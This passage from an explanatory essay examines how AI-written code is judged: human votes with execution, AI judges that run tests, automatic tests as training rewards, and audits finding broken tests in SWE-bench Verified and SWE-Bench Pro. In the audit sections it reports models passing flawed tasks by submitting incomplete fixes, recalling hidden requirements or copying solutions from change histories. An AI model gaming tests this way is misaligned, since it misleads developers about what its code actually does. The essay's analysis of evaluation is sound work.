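In five months of 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code had run. About 36% of the requests concerned web pages, 23% problem solving and 16% games.

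The study doesn't compare human votes with and without execution. Every vote in the final set came from a conversation in which code had run, so the votes can't show how often running the code changed someone's mind. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of the conversations and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, but they ran the programs too. The researchers rely on earlier studies for the claim that people often misjudge correctness from the code alone.

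The gain they did measure concerns AI judges. They asked 15 models to predict each vote, choosing between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, with and without the output of the programs:

| AI judge | Matched the vote without output | Matched the vote with output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

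Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. The two that got worse, both from the InternVL3 family, may have had trouble with the images. They still improved on problem solving, where the output is probably text more often than a screenshot.

A judge can still match a vote by repeating the voter's mistake. Screenshots may encourage this if the voters chose the more attractive of two pages and missed a fault in it.

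### What a run leaves unseen

Running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried, so Program A still looks correct unless the rater tries a week of frost.

Records from the website suggest that many users do very little testing. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a web page, game or other interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. One user asked for an event planner, picked a date, entered a time and a video link, and created an event with a placeholder name. The user then called the design boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. These actions confirm that the form accepts ordinary input, but they don't show what happens when the name is missing or two people edit the same event. The recordings don't include time spent reading code, so the whole check may have taken longer.

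Security flaws are even harder to see, because a vulnerable program often works perfectly for an honest user. Two login pages can look identical even if one inserts whatever the user types straight into a database command. The rater would have to attack both pages to see the difference by running them. The paper lists correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design among the website's optional ratings, but not security.

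Maintainability is how easily the next programmer can change the code. A shop's website might calculate the price in one place or repeat the calculation in six, and customers will see the same price either way. The repetition causes trouble later, when someone updates only five of the six copies. A rater has to read the code to notice the repetition, so a team that has raters run the code instead of reading it would lose this information.

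Running the code could also make raters more easily swayed by presentation. A scientific simulation with smooth animation may look right to a rater even if the physics is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing how often raters accept faulty simulations before and after watching them run.

### AI judges that run code

An AI judge can write and run tests for every pair, which addresses the shortage of human time. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with OpenAI models as judges. The 310 pairs came from the competition-level problems in APPS, a collection Wen and colleagues also used. When a judge had access to a code interpreter, the interpreter could write and run tests for each program and return its conclusion to the judge.

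Without execution, the judges chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With execution, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 31% to 71%, and ArenaHard's rose from 38% to 72%. ArenaHard is a set-up that gives GPT-4o longer instructions and asks it to write its own answer first.

The low starting scores probably reflect the judges' preferences in style as much as their ability to assess correctness. The correct programs were existing solutions that came with the problems, and GPT-4 had written all the wrong ones. A judge that favoured GPT-4's style would therefore repeatedly choose the wrong program. Findeis and colleagues note the difference in style and suggest that the judges may have favoured text similar to their own output.

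As a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-3.5 Turbo never found a fault without the test results and picked GPT-4's program 69% of the time because of its style. If the test results only stopped it from judging on style, its score would rise from 31% to 50%. It would then have to find the fault in only 42% of the pairs to reach 71%. On these assumptions, nearly half of the 40-point gain would come from removing a style preference that lowered the score unusually far because of how the programs were chosen. Pairs in which the same model wrote both programs would give a cleaner estimate.

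The judges still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs after running code. A model that writes its own tests can overlook the same unusual input as the model that wrote the program. Running code also reduced accuracy by up to 9% on easier pairs, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that it introduced new errors. A developer would therefore do better to run code on pairs where the judge is otherwise unreliable.

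To test written explanations, the study's researchers also had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers and then put errors into one answer of each pair. Three non-expert human raters recorded a tie 18% of the time and otherwise picked the answer without the added errors in about 77% of cases. GPT-4o scored 63% with a short instruction and 81% when a tool looked up each claim on the web, but it reached 78% without any search when given the longer ArenaHard instructions. On hard mathematics problems, the judges with tools reached only about 56%, and ArenaHard did better without tools.

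People didn't judge the code pairs in any of these experiments, so the results don't show whether an AI judge that can run the code is better than a programmer with the same tools. Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist raters in 2025, although they had access to the strongest models. That suggests the companies found human judgements worth paying for, but it doesn't show which tasks they needed them for.

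### Automatic tests as the reward

For many programs, a developer can use automatic tests instead of a judge. The policy writes a program, a computer runs it on a set of inputs, and the policy gets a reward if every output matches the expected one. Comments, length and a confident introduction don't affect the result. Program A will always fail a test with readings of −5 and −3.

To test a program automatically, someone must turn the request into inputs and expected results, so the request must be precise enough to settle what those results are. The program also needs an environment with the right packages and data, and the policy must not be able to read or change the tests. Wang and colleagues say that developers use rewards based on automatic checks for mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming, but still stress human feedback where correctness is hard to verify.

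An incomplete set of tests can miss the same bug the rater missed. If no test includes a week of frost, Program A passes, just as it did when the rater tried 12, 19 and 15 degrees. A fixed set of tests gives the same wrong verdict every time, whereas among many raters, a few would probably try a negative number, and their preferences would appear in the data.

Still, an incomplete test that gives a broken program the same reward as a correct one does less damage than a rater who prefers the broken one. The test becomes a problem when the policy seldom writes a correct program, because most of the rewarded programs may then be wrong, as in the experiment that trained a model on two simple tests.

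### How often the tests are wrong

The best recent evidence on faulty tests comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring models. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from a public Python project, along with the project's code, and the model must fix the problem without seeing the tests. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, and others check that the rest of the project still works.

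OpenAI assembled a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500, all problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, despite the earlier screening.

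The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned. A model could fix the problem and still fail because it had chosen a different name. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, so the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

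The audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good code and unlikely to find tests that accept bad code. Accepting bad code is the more dangerous error when tests are used as a reward, and it resembles a human rater approving wrong code.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents examined the suspicious tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 27.4% of the benchmark broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review put the figure at 34.1%.

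This time the auditors also looked for tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The agent review found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers found them in 9.4% and reported this problem more often than any other. The agents helped to find broken tasks quickly, but they missed many of these inadequate tests.

The scores also suggest that models pass broken tasks. The leading model passed 80.3% of the benchmark. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least a quarter of the tasks that the agent review flagged as broken. It might have submitted an incomplete fix, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution. OpenAI found an example of such recall in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 remembered it from the project's release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI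 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks in these audits, so an independent audit would be more convincing. The audits also don't cover the tests that laboratories use for training, which may be better. But training tests taken from the same kind of public project would have the same weaknesses, and the consequences would be worse because a faulty reward changes what the model learns, not just its score. Overly strict tests would reward guessing or remembering particular names, and weak ones would reward unfinished work.

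Automatic rewards still depend on human judgement, because people write and check the tests. Writing tests is a better use of an expert's time than rating programs one by one, because one good test can check every program that the policy writes for that task. A developer can also show raters only the programs that pass. The raters' preferences would then mostly concern clarity and design, although those programs could still have faults that the tests missed.

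### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist raters | Faults that take programming knowledge to recognise | Details that specialists also overlook, and subjects outside their field | Several skilled people per pair |
| Rules for skipping tasks | Guesses by people who can't read code | Wrong technical explanations without code, and gaps in a specialist's knowledge | Sorting tasks and finding other raters for them |
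| Running the code | Crashes, broken pages and wrong results on the inputs tried | Rare inputs, most security flaws and poor maintainability | A safe place to run programs, and time to try them |
| AI judges that run code | Many faults in hard problems | Faults that the judge's own tests miss; it can also add errors on easy problems | Extra computing for every pair |
| Automatic tests as the reward | Every failure on a tested input | Untested requirements, and the quality of explanations | Writing tests and having experts check them |
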